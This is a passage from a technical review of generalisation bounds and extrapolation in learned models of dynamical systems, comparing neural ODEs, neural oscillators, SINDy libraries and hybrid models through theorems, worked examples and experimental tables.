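Counting parameters instead of multiplying norms takes most of the exponential growth out of the generalisation gap. The method of Song and colleagues places a grid of spacing r over all allowed parameter values. With P parameters, each in a range of width D, the grid has at most (1 + D/r)ᴾ points. The probability of a large gap at any one point is so small that a bound for all points together costs only the logarithm of their number. Every other setting of the parameters lies within r of a grid point, and moving there changes the loss by at most Gr, where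 G is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters. For losses between 0 and 1, the largest gap in the class is therefore at most

2Gr + √((P ln(1 + D/r) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The effect of a change in the parameters grows along the trajectory, so G contains a factor like e^(LT). But we can choose r freely, and setting r = 1/(Gn) makes the first term 2/n. The logarithm in the second term is then about ln(DGn), so e^(LT) adds only LT to it. With a thousand parameters, a million samples, D = 1 and G = e^(LT), the bound is 0.11 at LT = 10 and 0.24 at LT = 100.

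In the example for Theorem 2, with a network of 1,000 weights, B = 2, k = 3 and H = 10, the same method needs a few hundred thousand samples to bring the bound on the gap in squared error down to 1, instead of 10²⁰. Another rollout step adds fewer than 20,000 to the number of samples needed, whereas under Theorem 2 it multiplies that number by 64.

Long forecasts are still difficult because the gap is only one part of the error. Song and colleagues divide the total into four parts: approximation, numerical solution, generalisation and optimisation. If the best available network differs slightly from the true function, or the solver's steps are too long, the system amplifies the discrepancy by a factor that can again grow like e^(LT). When the learned term depends on the state, its own Lipschitz constant adds to the exponent. Their bound also keeps the optimisation error as a separate term,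 because longer training does not guarantee the lowest possible loss. Theorem 2 has no separate terms for the approximation and optimisation errors because it assumes that the training loss is negligible.

The paper's main results concern learned functions of time, such as a changing transmission rate in an epidemic. It covers state-dependent terms only briefly. In its epidemic simulations, the solver's resolution affected the accuracy of the continuous trajectory even when training losses were similar.

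Verma and Kumar's bound is intended for neural ODEs with a general nonlinear vector field. It falls as 1/√n and does not depend on the network's width, but it includes an upper limit on the size of the solution. That limit grows exponentially with the product of time and the network's Lipschitz constant.

The proof also has a serious gap. It counts the different curves a solution can trace over *time*, but the difference between training loss and true loss depends on how many ways the model can send n different starting states to n end states. With one state variable, the two counting problems are similar because trajectories cannot cross, so the end state always increases with the starting state. With two or more variables there is no such order, and limiting how each curve moves in time does not limit the number of ways to send starting states to end states in this way.

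Verma and Kumar's experiments are consistent with a link between the Lipschitz constant and the gap, but none involves forecasting. Verma and Kumar fitted a sine function of two inputs and classified handwritten digits and small photographs. On the images, they recorded the Lipschitz constant and the gap after each round of training, and the two rose together. Since both tend to rise as training continues, the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

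The strongest recent result is about a more specialised model, the neural oscillator. *Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (Huang, Zuev and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that map the whole history of a load, such as ground shaking, to the response of a structure. A neural oscillator consists of a second-order differential equation with a small network on its right-hand side, and another network that turns the solution into the output. It is trained on n independent pairs of load and response, each lasting for time T.

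The proof again uses a parameter count, so the factor e^(2T(L+1)), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the first network, appears inside a logarithm. The estimation error therefore grows only like T^(3/2)/√n. This error is the squared error added up over the whole period, so the average per unit of time grows like √T. This part of the bound does not require the true system to be stable.

If the system is stable, meaning that any two solutions under the same load converge, the summed approximation error grows only in proportion to T and shrinks as the networks get wider. Chaotic systems do not meet this condition. Another theorem by Huang and colleagues covers much more general maps from load to response, but it can require enormous networks. With one input and ten internal variables, halving one part of the approximation error requires a network 2¹² = 4,096 times as deep.

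The test of these rates used a simulated structure that has five moving masses and deforms permanently in earthquakes. As the number of training samples n rose from 400 to 3,200, the squared error fell as n to the power −0.5, as the theory predicts. Below 400 samples, it fell faster. When the time span T rose from 5 to 30 seconds with the number of samples fixed, the error in predicting the largest displacement so far grew as T to the power 1.5, also as predicted. A penalty on the weights, meant to keep the Lipschitz constants small, reduced the error considerably with 100 or 200 samples. However, the training and test earthquakes came from the same distribution, and each network predicted only over the length of time it was trained on.

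## Why a small generalisation gap does not guarantee extrapolation

The remaining premise in Gao and colleagues' argument, P3, is that a larger generalisation gap means worse extrapolation. Both losses in that gap are averages over the same distribution of states. If that distribution contains only small swings of the pendulum, neither loss depends on what the model predicts near the top. Two models that agree on small swings therefore have the same gap, however much they differ at θ = 3. For new states, a model can extrapolate badly despite a small gap or well despite a large one. P3 is more plausible for longer forecasts that stay where the data are, because there the true loss measures the error of the field that the forecast uses.

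### A tiny class that cannot extrapolate and a huge one that can

Consider the functions

f(x) = ax + b max(0, x − 1)

and suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The second term is zero at every one of them, so on the sample the class behaves like the straight lines ax. If a lies between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√n, or 0.03 for a thousand measurements, whatever the range of b. The gap is therefore small. But the prediction at x = 3 is 3a + 2b, and the data contain no information about b. Gradient descent never changes b, because b has no effect on the training loss, so the prediction at x = 3 depends on the value b happened to have when training started. A penalty on large coefficients would set b to zero, which is correct only if the true function has no kink at 1.

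*Analytic* functions are the opposite case. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Finitely many parameters can't describe this class, and its capacity is as large as possible, since some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through any n points with different inputs. Yet the exact values of an analytic function on an interval determine it on the whole line. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, all derivatives of their difference are zero there. The Taylor series of the difference is then zero, so the functions also agree a little beyond the interval. Repeating this argument extends the agreement to the whole line.

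This only works with exact values. Adding 0.001x²⁰ to an analytic function changes it by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but by about 3.5 million at x = 3.

### How errors grow outside the data

If two polynomials of degree j differ by at most E on the interval from −1 to 1, they can differ by as much as E·Tⱼ(3) at x = 3, by a classical result of Chebyshev. The Chebyshev polynomials Tⱼ start with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x, and each later one is 2x times the previous one minus the one before that. At x = 3 their values are 1, 3, 17, 99, 577 and so on, growing by a factor of about 5.8 with each degree. Two polynomials of degree nine can therefore differ by about 3.9 million times E at x = 3.

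The proof uses the fact that Tⱼ alternately touches −1 and 1 a total of j + 1 times on the interval. Suppose another polynomial of degree j stays within the same limits there but is larger than Tⱼ at x = 3. If we scale it down to equal Tⱼ at x = 3, it lies strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval, so Tⱼ must cross it between consecutive touching points, j times in all. The two polynomials then agree at j + 1 points, including x = 3. Two different polynomials of degree j can agree at no more than j points, so no such polynomial exists.

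For several classes, the table gives the largest possible difference at x = 3 between two members of the same class, first when they agree exactly on the interval and then when they differ there by up to 0.001.

| class | parameters | exact agreement | agreement to within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight lines | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| ax + b max(0, x − 1) | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |
| cubic polynomials | 4 | 0 | 0.099 |
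| polynomials of degree nine | 10 | 0 | 3,881 |
| functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 | infinitely many | 4 | 4.001 |
| analytic functions | infinitely many | 0 | unlimited |

Among the polynomials, the larger class extrapolates worse, as Gao and colleagues' argument predicts, because a larger class of the same kind contains more functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. A larger class does not always extrapolate worse than a smaller one of a different kind. The Lipschitz class is far larger than the polynomials of degree nine, but members that agree on the data can differ by only 4 at x = 3, because each has a slope of at most 1. De Oliveira and colleagues' guarantee for smooth networks relies on the same fact. Polynomial errors grow much less close to the data. At x = 1.1, the growth factor is 2 for a cubic and 27 for degree nine.

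A simple experiment shows the same reversal with trained models. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) fitted two models to noise-free values of sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. The models were SINDy with polynomial terms up to degree nine and a neural network with five hidden layers of 256 units. They then repeated the experiment with sin x and cos x as the inputs instead of x. Errors are percentages of the average size of the true function.

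| model | input | error inside the interval | error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | x | 0.0% | above 9,999% |
| network | x | 0.3% | 156% |
| SINDy | sin x, cos x | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With x as the input, the network's curve levels off outside the interval, while the polynomial diverges rapidly. The network's predictions there are still useless, since always predicting zero would give an error of 100 per cent. Given the right inputs, the same network extrapolated almost perfectly, although its fit inside the interval did not improve. When the training data came from a polynomial of degree nine instead of a sine, SINDy's error outside the interval was 0.0 per cent and the network's was 100.5 per cent.

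Another of their comparisons holds the number of parameters fixed at two. The data were noisy values of y = x² for x between 1 and 2. Fitting a straight line to log y against log x gives a power law, and fitting one to log y against x gives an exponential. Inside the interval, the power law had an error of 1.0 per cent and the exponential 3.2 per cent. Between 2 and 10, the power law had an error of 3.2 per cent and the exponential more than 9,999 per cent.

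### Identifiability

In these examples, extrapolation depends on whether the model is identifiable, that is, whether the data exclude every other member of the class. Identifiability depends on both the class and the data, so a class can be identifiable from one data set and not from another. If two lists of library coefficients both fit exact data perfectly, their difference gives a weighted sum of library functions that is zero at every measured state. The model is therefore identifiable if the only such sum has all weights zero, that is, if the eigenvalue constant c in the library bound is positive.

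With noisy data, many functions are compatible with the measurements, and the practical question is whether they also agree where the user wants predictions. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for the case of two candidate functions. Let D be their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs and s the noise level. For any test based on n measurements, the probability of choosing correctly, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

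Φ(√n D / 2s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The limit covers cross-validation, which holds back part of the data for testing, because the held-back data come from the same inputs.

Between −π and π, sin x and its Taylor polynomial of degree nine, x − x³/6 + … + x⁹/362,880, differ by at most 0.007, and their root-mean-square difference D is 0.00145. With a thousand measurements from this interval and noise of 0.1, no test can guarantee more than a 59 per cent chance of picking the right function. Guaranteeing 95 per cent takes at least 51,000 measurements. Yet at x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 796. Data from outside the interval can distinguish them with far fewer measurements. At x = 1.5π they differ by 0.56, so one measurement with the same noise identifies the right function with a probability of 99.7 per cent.

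Separately from their error bounds, Gao and colleagues also write that sparse identification makes a network more likely to find the governing physics, which they consider fundamentally important for extrapolation. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) more explicitly bases SINDy's ability to generalise on two assumptions: the library contains the true model, and there is enough training data to identify it. If both hold, good extrapolation follows without any assumption about the generalisation gap.

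### From one basin to another

Göring and colleagues apply this idea to multistable systems. They call a learning problem *strictly learnable* if every model in the class that reproduces the system perfectly in the training basins also does so in the other basins. They judge a reproduction by comparing long-run behaviour from each starting state, using either the time that trajectories spend in different regions or the attractors and their Lyapunov exponents. If a model misses an attractor, the model's error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

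Their first theorem shows that the problem is strictly learnable with a library if two conditions hold. The library must contain the true terms, and the data must include a trajectory along which no weighted sum of library functions stays at zero unless all the weights are zero. One such trajectory in a single basin then determines the behaviour in all the others.

The Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys, shows how this works. With the constants that Göring and colleagues use, its equations are

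dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5y

The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. Suppose the data contain one exact trajectory that spirals into the right-hand resting state, and the library contains all ten products of x and y up to degree three. If two different lists of coefficients fitted the data for the same equation, their difference would give a nonzero cubic polynomial that is zero all along the spiral. The spiral crosses every straight line through the resting state infinitely often, but a cubic has at most three zeros on a line unless it is zero along the whole line. The polynomial would therefore be zero on every line through the resting state, and so everywhere, which contradicts its being nonzero. Only one list of coefficients for each equation fits the data, and these coefficients also describe the left-hand valley.

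Göring and colleagues confirmed the theorem on a harder, Lorenz-like system with two separate chaotic attractors. SINDy reproduced both attractors when given the correct polynomial library and one trajectory from one basin.

The theorem assumes exact data, and noise considerably weakens its conclusion. The later turns of the Duffing spiral are too small to measure, and near the resting state x³ is almost linear in x. The regression can then hardly separate the x and x³ terms, even though c is still positive.

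The second theorem concerns the class of all vector fields with continuous first derivatives, which Göring and colleagues use as an idealisation of networks without built-in knowledge. For a multistable system, this class contains infinitely many fields that are perfect in the training basin and wrong in another. The proof constructs them directly. Let f be the true field. Choose a small region in the unseen basin, away from its attractor, and a smooth bump function Λ that equals 1 inside the region and falls to exactly 0 just outside it. Let s be a field that points towards some state in the region, and define

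g = f + Λ (s − f)

In the training basin, Λ is zero, so g equals f and no measurement there can distinguish them. Inside the chosen region, g equals s, so trajectories that start near the chosen state stay near it instead of moving to the true attractor. Each choice of state gives another false model. Neither more data from the training basin nor a different loss function helps.

This result shows that bad models exist, but not that training selects one. Göring and colleagues tested that separately, and their networks generally failed in the unseen basin. Actual networks also differ from the idealised class. A network with tanh units is analytic, so it cannot match an analytic system exactly throughout one basin and differ from it in the next. But it can come extremely close to doing so, which is just as bad when the data are finite and noisy.

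The two theorems also make very different assumptions, since only the first assumes that the user knows a short list containing the true terms. The length of that list is not the main reason the first theorem works, because the argument about the spiral holds for polynomials of any degree. With exact data, a library of degree thirty is therefore identifiable too. But adding one bump function that is zero outside the left-hand valley to the cubic library would make the library unidentifiable from any trajectory in the right-hand valley. The bump function would play the same role as max(0, x − 1) in the two-parameter example.

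### Data that hide a term

The condition on the trajectory can fail even with the right library. Suppose the measured trajectory runs around the unit circle. At every measured state x² + y² = 1, so the library columns for 1, x² and y² are linearly dependent and c is 0. Any term containing the factor 1 − x² − y² is invisible in the data. For example, the equations

dx/dt = y + kx(1 − x² − y²)

dy/dt = −x + ky(1 − x² − y²)

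have the same solution on the circle for every value of k. With k = 0, they describe a frictionless oscillator that can circle at any distance from the origin. With k = 1, all trajectories except the resting state at the origin spiral towards the unit circle. With k = −1, trajectories that start inside the circle fall to the origin, and those that start outside escape to infinity.

For a library of polynomials up to degree three, Göring and colleagues find three independent invisible combinations: 1 − x² − y² and its products with x and y. The data therefore leave three of the ten dimensions of each equation's coefficient vector unconstrained.

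Sparsity resolves this only sometimes. When many lists of coefficients fit exactly, least-squares software commonly returns the one with the smallest length. For the circle data, this gives

dx/dt = 0.67y + 0.33x²y + 0.33y³

and a matching equation for y. A threshold of 0.1 removes none of these terms. The resulting model is perfect on the unit circle, but at a distance of 3 from the origin it turns 3.7 times as fast as the frictionless oscillator. A threshold of 0.4 removes the two cubic terms, and the refit then gives dx/dt = y. This is the right answer if k is 0. If k is 1, the data are identical, so SINDy gives the same answer and it is wrong.

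Göring and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a system with two closed loops, where the outer loop is the unit circle. SINDy, using polynomials up to degree six, recovered the field from a trajectory that included the inner loop, but not from one that stayed on the outer loop.

Before trusting a model, users can check for this by computing the Gram matrix from the measured states and looking for eigenvalues at or near zero. Bao and Kutz point out that, for Gaussian noise in the derivatives, the information in the data does not depend on the true coefficients, so users can run the check without knowing them. The limit cycle of the Van der Pol oscillator passes this check because no polynomial equation describes that curve.

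If the check fails, one can delete library functions until the fit is unique. Göring and colleagues prove that this restores strict learnability, but the remaining library must still contain the true terms, which one cannot confirm from the data. Measuring another trajectory is safer. For the frictionless oscillator, a second circle with radius 2 is enough for the cubic library, because any nonzero polynomial that vanishes on both circles has both 1 − x² − y² and 4 − x² − y² as factors, so its degree is at least four.

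The problem is common in systems that conserve energy. Along any trajectory of a frictionless pendulum, ω²/2 − cos θ is constant, so the library columns for 1, ω² and cos θ are linearly dependent if the data come from a single trajectory. Including trajectories with enough different energies can remove this dependence, as the two circles show. Göring and colleagues describe systems in which every trajectory satisfies such an equation as not learnable, which is too pessimistic for such data.

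### How many solutions identify an equation

*Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) studies how precisely a whole set of solutions determines an equation. It compares two equations by their solutions up to a time T from all starting states in a region Q. The distance between the equations is the largest distance from any solution of one to the nearest solution of the other. If this distance is zero, data from Q cannot distinguish the two equations.

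They begin with different equations that share solutions. One pair is linear:

- dx/dt = x, dy/dt = x + y
- dx/dt = x, dy/dt = 5x + y

From any starting state with x = 0, both pairs of equations give the same exponential growth in y, because x stays at zero and never affects y. From the state (1, 0), y reaches 2.7 after one time unit under the first pair and 13.6 under the second.

The Korteweg–De Vries equation, a model of waves in shallow water, is another example. It has solutions in which a single hump travels at a constant speed without changing shape. The same hump solves a much simpler equation, in which every wave moves in one direction at that speed. The two equations can be told apart only with a second hump of a different height, because taller humps travel faster in the Korteweg–De Vries equation but not in the simpler one.

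For linear equations dx/dt = Ax, Pan and Bölcskei prove that the distance between the solution sets is proportional to the distance between the matrices, up to constant factors. If the solutions nearly agree, then so do the matrices, and the matrix determines the field everywhere. The region Q can be any ball around the origin, no matter how small. However, the constant in their guarantee is proportional to the ball's radius, so shrinking the ball by a factor of 100 makes the bound on the matrix error 100 times larger for the same error in the solutions.

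With m state variables, m solutions from the ball are enough to determine the matrix if their starting states are linearly independent. If the starting states do not span the whole space, some pairs of different matrices give identical data. Göring and colleagues' theorem needs only one trajectory, but it covers different cases. A damped oscillator spirals through all directions in its plane, so one trajectory fixes its matrix. For dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y, every trajectory stays on a straight line through the origin, so one is not enough.

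The results are weaker if the user knows only that the field has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the solution sets differ by a small δ, the two fields can differ on Q by order √δ. The square root arises because two fields can differ by h in a narrow region. The Lipschitz constant forces that region to be at least about h/L wide, so a trajectory may spend a time proportional to h there and pick up a difference proportional to h². Pan and Bölcskei compared 600 small random ReLU networks and found that their solutions differed by more than this bound requires. They leave the best possible exponent open.

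In the worst case, the solutions that start in Q do not identify a Lipschitz field outside Q. Pan and Bölcskei prove this with the one-variable equation dx/dt = 0, whose solutions are constant. Adding a hat-shaped bump to the field outside Q changes no solution that starts in Q, so a known limit on the field's slopes does not rule out such false models. Göring and colleagues' second theorem uses nearly the same construction. The example is extreme, because in most systems trajectories leave Q and provide information about the states they visit.

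By contrast, two polynomial equations of the form dx/dt = xʲ + lower powers of x are identical if they have the same solutions from j different starting states. The difference between the two polynomials is then zero at j points, and because its degree is at most j − 1, it must be zero everywhere. But this again requires exact agreement. Two such polynomials of degree nine that differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1 can differ by 666 at x = 3.

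Pan and Bölcskei also calculate how much data their guarantees require. The guarantee for learning a Lipschitz field on Q to within an error E uses on the order of (1/E)²ᵐ solutions, with the time between readings of order E². For linear equations, m solutions are enough, with readings spaced at order E. Ignoring constants, with E = 0.1 and three variables (m = 3), that is a million solutions for the Lipschitz class and three for the linear one. The proof shows only that the larger number is sufficient, although Pan and Bölcskei present it as a minimum.

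They also measure capacity by counting how many equations in each class are distinguishable at accuracy E. This count grows like a power of 1/E for linear equations, but exponentially in a power of 1/E for Lipschitz equations in one variable. A large class can therefore require far more data to learn the field inside Q, as the argument from expressive power suggests. Even unlimited data from a system that never leaves Q would not determine a general Lipschitz field outside Q, whereas a linear field is fixed everywhere once it is known inside Q.

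## What happens when the library is wrong or too large

The error bound for sparse library models assumes that the library contains the true field. Without that assumption, the bound gains a second term.

### The misspecification error

Suppose the library cannot represent the true field f exactly. Let ξ now be the coefficients that least squares would return at the measured states if there were no noise, and write

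f(x) = φ(x)·ξ + h(x)

The remainder h is the *misspecification error* (earlier, h was the learned field). Least squares leaves a remainder that is orthogonal to every library column at the measured states, so h does not disturb the fitted coefficients. Only noise separates ξ̂ from ξ, exactly as before. At a state z, however, the learned field is now off by φ(z)·(ξ − ξ̂) + h(z). If h is at most h_max everywhere the prediction goes, Grönwall's inequality gives

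expected d(T) ≤ ((e^(LT) − 1)/L) × (M s √(p/(cn)) + h_max)

The noise term falls as 1/√n, but h_max does not depend on n. With s = 0.1, p = 10, c = 1, M = 1 and h_max = 0.001, the two are equal at n = 100,000, and more data can at most halve the bound. *Long-time predictive modeling of nonlinear dynamical systems using neural networks* (Pan and Duraisamy, 2018) similarly splits rollout error into local errors and their amplification.

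The training data can limit h only near the measured states. For example, a pendulum library might contain θ and θ³ but no sine. With exact data at angles spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best fit to sin θ is 0.998θ − 0.158θ³. Its error is at most about 0.001 in that range, but reaches 1.4 at θ = 3 and 33 after a full turn, at θ = 2π.

Göring and colleagues point out that if a library fails even on the training data, it probably lacks crucial terms. But as the example shows, an incomplete library can still fit the training data well.

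### Experiments with missing terms

Göring and colleagues also removed the cubic term from SINDy's library for the Duffing oscillator, the ball in a landscape with two valleys. The learned field was then at best correct locally. A library of degree two shows why. The ball can rest only where the force is zero, and the true force x − 0.1x³ is zero at three places, the two valley floors and the hilltop between them. A quadratic has at most two zeros, so it cannot describe both valleys. Close to the right-hand floor, the best quadratic is roughly

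4x − 0.95x² − 3.16

Half a unit from that floor, its error is about 0.01, which is easy to miss. At the left-hand floor, where the true force is zero, it gives a force of −25, and the model ball accelerates to the left without limit.

In 2018, Pan and Duraisamy compared SINDy with small neural networks on an oscillator whose equations contain the factor

x₂ / (1 + (x₂/0.52)⁴)

This factor rises to 0.30 near x₂ = 0.4 and then falls almost to zero, reaching 0.009 at x₂ = 2. No cubic polynomial can follow such a curve. As Pan and Duraisamy expected, SINDy with a cubic library did worse than the network. It misfitted the field across the region they examined, while the network's error stayed below 0.1 around the training trajectory. But the network's error also grew far from that trajectory, so its advantage was in fitting the data rather than extrapolating. On the Van der Pol oscillator, whose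 equations are cubic, SINDy recovered the field almost perfectly throughout the region, while the network had large errors in the corners, where there was little data.

Published tests may overstate how well polynomial libraries work. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems and found that low-order polynomial systems dominate the benchmarks. They counted only six uses of experimental data and three of multistable systems. For a system such as the climate or the brain, they consider polynomials a convenient simplification at best.

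### A force law that is slightly wrong

Experiments with next-generation reservoir computing directly measure the effect of a small misspecification error. The method, which has no reservoir despite its name, computes a library of functions from the current state and a few past states, then uses linear regression to predict the change over the next time step. *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing* (Zhang and Cornelius, 2022) notes its similarity to SINDy. The main differences are that it uses past states and that its regression penalises large coefficients but keeps every term.

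They tested it on a magnetic pendulum, an iron bob that swings above three magnets at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Friction eventually brings the bob to rest near one of the magnets, and the task is to predict which one from the point of release. The basins are finely interleaved, so a tiny change in the starting point can change the outcome. Most of the models learned from 100 trajectories:

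| nonlinear functions in the library | correct predictions |
|---|---|
| exact magnetic forces | 98.6% |
| exact magnetic forces, one training trajectory | 85.0% |
| magnetic forces with magnets misplaced by up to 0.01 | below 50% |
| 1,000 bump-shaped functions with random centres | 53.4% |
| none (random guessing) | 33.3% |

The second row agrees with Göring and colleagues' theorem that one trajectory from one basin can determine the others when the library is right. The third row shows how quickly this advantage disappears when the library is slightly wrong.

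Zhang and Cornelius call this a mismatch of about 1 per cent, but the error in the force is larger. The bob hangs only 0.2 above the plane of the magnets, so the force changes steeply with position. Moving a magnet by 0.01 changes the sideways force directly above it by 1.25, about 13 per cent of that magnet's strongest sideways pull. The interleaved basins then magnify the error. When Zhang and Cornelius raised the bob, which makes the basins simpler, the bump-shaped functions did much better, but polynomials still failed.

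The training errors did not reveal these failures. The model with 1,000 bumps had a root-mean-square training error of only 0.0005. Models of all kinds, including some with the exact forces, even predicted the wrong magnet for starting points in their own training data, because small one-step errors accumulate over a forecast.

### Why a huge library is no cure

Including every function that might matter makes the library grow very quickly as the number of variables increases. Racioppo (2026), in *AC-SINDy*, gives the number of products of exactly k variables out of d, with repeats allowed, as the binomial coefficient C(d + k − 1, k). Summing over degrees zero to three gives 20 functions for three variables (1 + 3 + 6 + 10) and 286 for ten (1 + 10 + 55 + 220). Going from three variables to ten therefore increases the factor √p in the error bound 3.8-fold, even if the constant c stays the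 same.

It usually does not stay the same, because columns in a large library resemble one another. For data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cosine similarity is 0.975 between the columns for x³ and x⁵ and 0.993 between those for x⁷ and x⁹, where 1 would mean the two columns are proportional.

A larger library also gives noise more chances to produce a false term. Suppose two terms are true and the errors in the other coefficients are independent and normally distributed. With a threshold at three standard deviations, the probability that at least one false term survives is about 5 per cent for a library of 20 functions and 54 per cent for one of 286. A higher threshold reduces this risk but deletes more of the weak true terms.

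According to Göring and colleagues, deliberately choosing a very expressive library leaves the problem underspecified. Gonzalez (2026) writes in *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* that, in practice, several different equations then fit the data about equally well, and the choice between them depends on a threshold the user sets arbitrarily.

Even a huge library may not contain a good approximation. Zhang and Cornelius tried 6,188 features for the magnetic pendulum, including all products up to degree five of the current and two past states. The model was right only very close to each magnet. The magnetic force is smooth but has a sharp peak, and polynomial approximations of such functions improve slowly as the degree rises. Along a line that passes over a magnet, approximation theory implies that each extra degree reduces the best possible error by only about 13 per cent,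 so reducing it a thousandfold takes about fifty extra degrees. A full library of degree fifty in the pendulum's four state variables has 316,251 functions.

### When more data make a model unstable

Nearly dependent columns can also make a forecast diverge. In *How more data can hurt*, Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius (2024) gave the magnetic pendulum model the exact forces, noise-free data, and the current and previous states. The time step was 0.01, so the two states, and therefore their columns, were almost equal. The *condition number* of the whole table, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector, was about 10 billion. The columns for either state alone had a condition number of about a thousand.

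Velocity in the y direction should affect the acceleration in that direction with a coefficient of −0.2. The regression divided this effect between two large terms that nearly cancel:

| training trajectories | coefficient of current velocity | coefficient of previous velocity | wrong magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | −1.5 | 23% |
| 100 | 13.9 | −14.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 109.6 | −110.0 | 100% |

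With 1,000 trajectories, every forecast went to infinity, even though the model's fit to the true one-step motion kept improving. This happened because the two velocities in the training data always come from a real trajectory, but in a forecast, small errors disturb the relation between them and the large coefficients amplify the disturbance. With the coefficients in the last row, these two terms alone make a disturbance grow by about 5 per cent per step, or more than a hundredfold in one time unit, whereas with those in the second row it dies out.

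The coefficients grew because the penalty on them stayed fixed while the sum of squared errors grew with the amount of data. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty in proportion to the number of trajectories, the instability disappeared. Removing the past states also stabilised the model, but the model then needed unrealistically short time steps to fit well.

The cause was the similarity of the columns, not the size of the library, which had only 21 functions. SINDy normally uses no past states, so it avoids this source of near-dependence. If two of its columns are still nearly identical, its threshold does not prevent large coefficients that cancel each other.

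### Learned coordinates and compositional libraries

An alternative to enlarging the library is to look for coordinates in which a small one is enough. An encoder network turns the measurements into a few new variables, SINDy fits an equation to those variables, and a second network converts the result back to the original measurements. Racioppo credits Champion and colleagues with an early version, the 2019 SINDy autoencoder. SINDy-SHRED belongs to the same family of methods.

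The library bound then covers only the equation in the new coordinates. In a region without data, the encoder can map a state almost anywhere, so a prediction may start from the wrong point even if the equation is perfect. The coordinates are also not unique, since a smooth, invertible change of variables gives another equation that fits the same measurements. Sparsity helps choose between them but does not guarantee that the encoder is right at new states.

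AC-SINDy, Racioppo's own method, builds its functions by multiplying weighted sums of the state variables. With ten variables, one product of two such sums has 20 adjustable weights, while a list of all quadratic terms has 55 entries. Stacking these operations produces terms of higher degree. The method trains all the weights together and repeatedly removes those that contribute least. It suits equations that are short when written as products but have many terms when expanded.

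On noise-free data from a two-variable system, AC-SINDy found all the right terms with nearly correct coefficients. On the Lorenz system it added false ones. With noise of 0.05 in the two-variable system, the results were considerably worse:

| | dx/dt | dy/dt |
|---|---|---|
| truth | −0.1x + y | −2x − 0.1y − 0.5xy − 0.025y² |
| recovered | −0.08x + 0.55y | −2.14x − 0.57xy + 0.04x² |

Racioppo calls the coefficient deviations minor, but the recovered equations give small oscillations that are 23 per cent too slow and have less than half the correct damping. The experiments do not test extrapolation to new regions of state space.

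AC-SINDy also loses the linearity that makes a SINDy model's coefficients easy to identify. Its weights multiply one another, and different weights can produce the same function. Training may stop at a poor solution, and the coefficient bound no longer applies.

Gonzalez's approach fixes the structure of the equation and leaves the functions in it open. For an oscillator driven by a known force F, the template is

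acceleration + f₁(velocity) + f₂(position) = F(t)

Each of f₁ and f₂ can be a neural network, a polynomial or a sparse library. Gonzalez cites earlier proofs that the functions are unique for two families of second-order equations. If the template is right, data that cover a range of positions and a range of velocities determine the motion at new combinations of those positions and velocities. At positions outside the observed range, f₂ remains unknown unless the user adds knowledge such as a symmetry. In the Duffing oscillator, for example, the force at −x is the negative of the force at x, so a user who knows this can derive the curve in one valley from the curve in the other.

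### Adding a network to a library

Hybrid models keep the library and add a neural network to represent what the library lacks. In *Learning About Structural Errors in Models of Complex Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Levine and colleagues (2024) argue that correcting an existing model often takes less data than replacing it and may generalise better. They also warn that corrections fitted directly to derivative errors often make simulations unstable. To avoid harming the model, they favour sparse corrections that omit parameters with little measurable effect on the output.

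A network flexible enough to supply the missing terms can also learn terms that the library already has. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows that this happens when training uses a lasso penalty, which shrinks every coefficient. Suppose the true field is the sum of two library functions and the penalty reduces both coefficients from 1 to 0.9. A network fitted to the remainder learns 0.1 times each function. It may fit this remainder accurately on the data but extrapolate it poorly, while the library could have extrapolated it correctly. Penalizing the size of the network's output doesn't solve the problem, because a small output can still overlap with the library.

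OrthoReg penalises overlap between the library and the neural network. For each library function, it multiplies the function by the network's output at every measured state, averages the products and adds the square of that average to the training loss. The library should then account for everything it can express on the data, and the network for the rest.

Richter and Kilbertus first tested a damped pendulum with three extra forces, proportional to cos 3θ, e^(−θ²) and tanh ω. The library contained polynomials up to degree two and simple sines and cosines, but none of these forces. They then changed the pendulum's parameters and measured the squared error in the predicted derivatives, divided by the squared size of the true ones. The error was 3,400 for the library alone, 790 for a hybrid with an ordinary size penalty and about 2 for OrthoReg. The missing forces all stay bounded, while the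 quadratic terms used in their place keep growing, which probably explains the library-only model's error. OrthoReg improved greatly on both, but still did worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would score 1.

The Duffing test is closer to the question of new basins. The models learned from trajectories in the right-hand valley, and the library again lacked the cubic term. The table gives the squared error of the predicted trajectories on the same kind of scale, with the spread over repeated training runs for the unseen valley:

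| model | training valley | unseen valley |
|---|---|---|
| library alone | 0.48 | 11.0 ± 6.1 |
| library and network, size penalty | 0.54 | 7.5 ± 6.2 |
| OrthoReg | 0.56 | 4.9 ± 0.4 |

Standard SINDy with a threshold diverged even in the training valley. OrthoReg has the lowest average error in the unseen valley and a much smaller spread, but it does not predict the motion there. Its error is higher than that of a model that always brings the ball to rest on the wrong valley floor. Such a model scores 4 once the ball has stopped, because it is off by the distance between the two floors.

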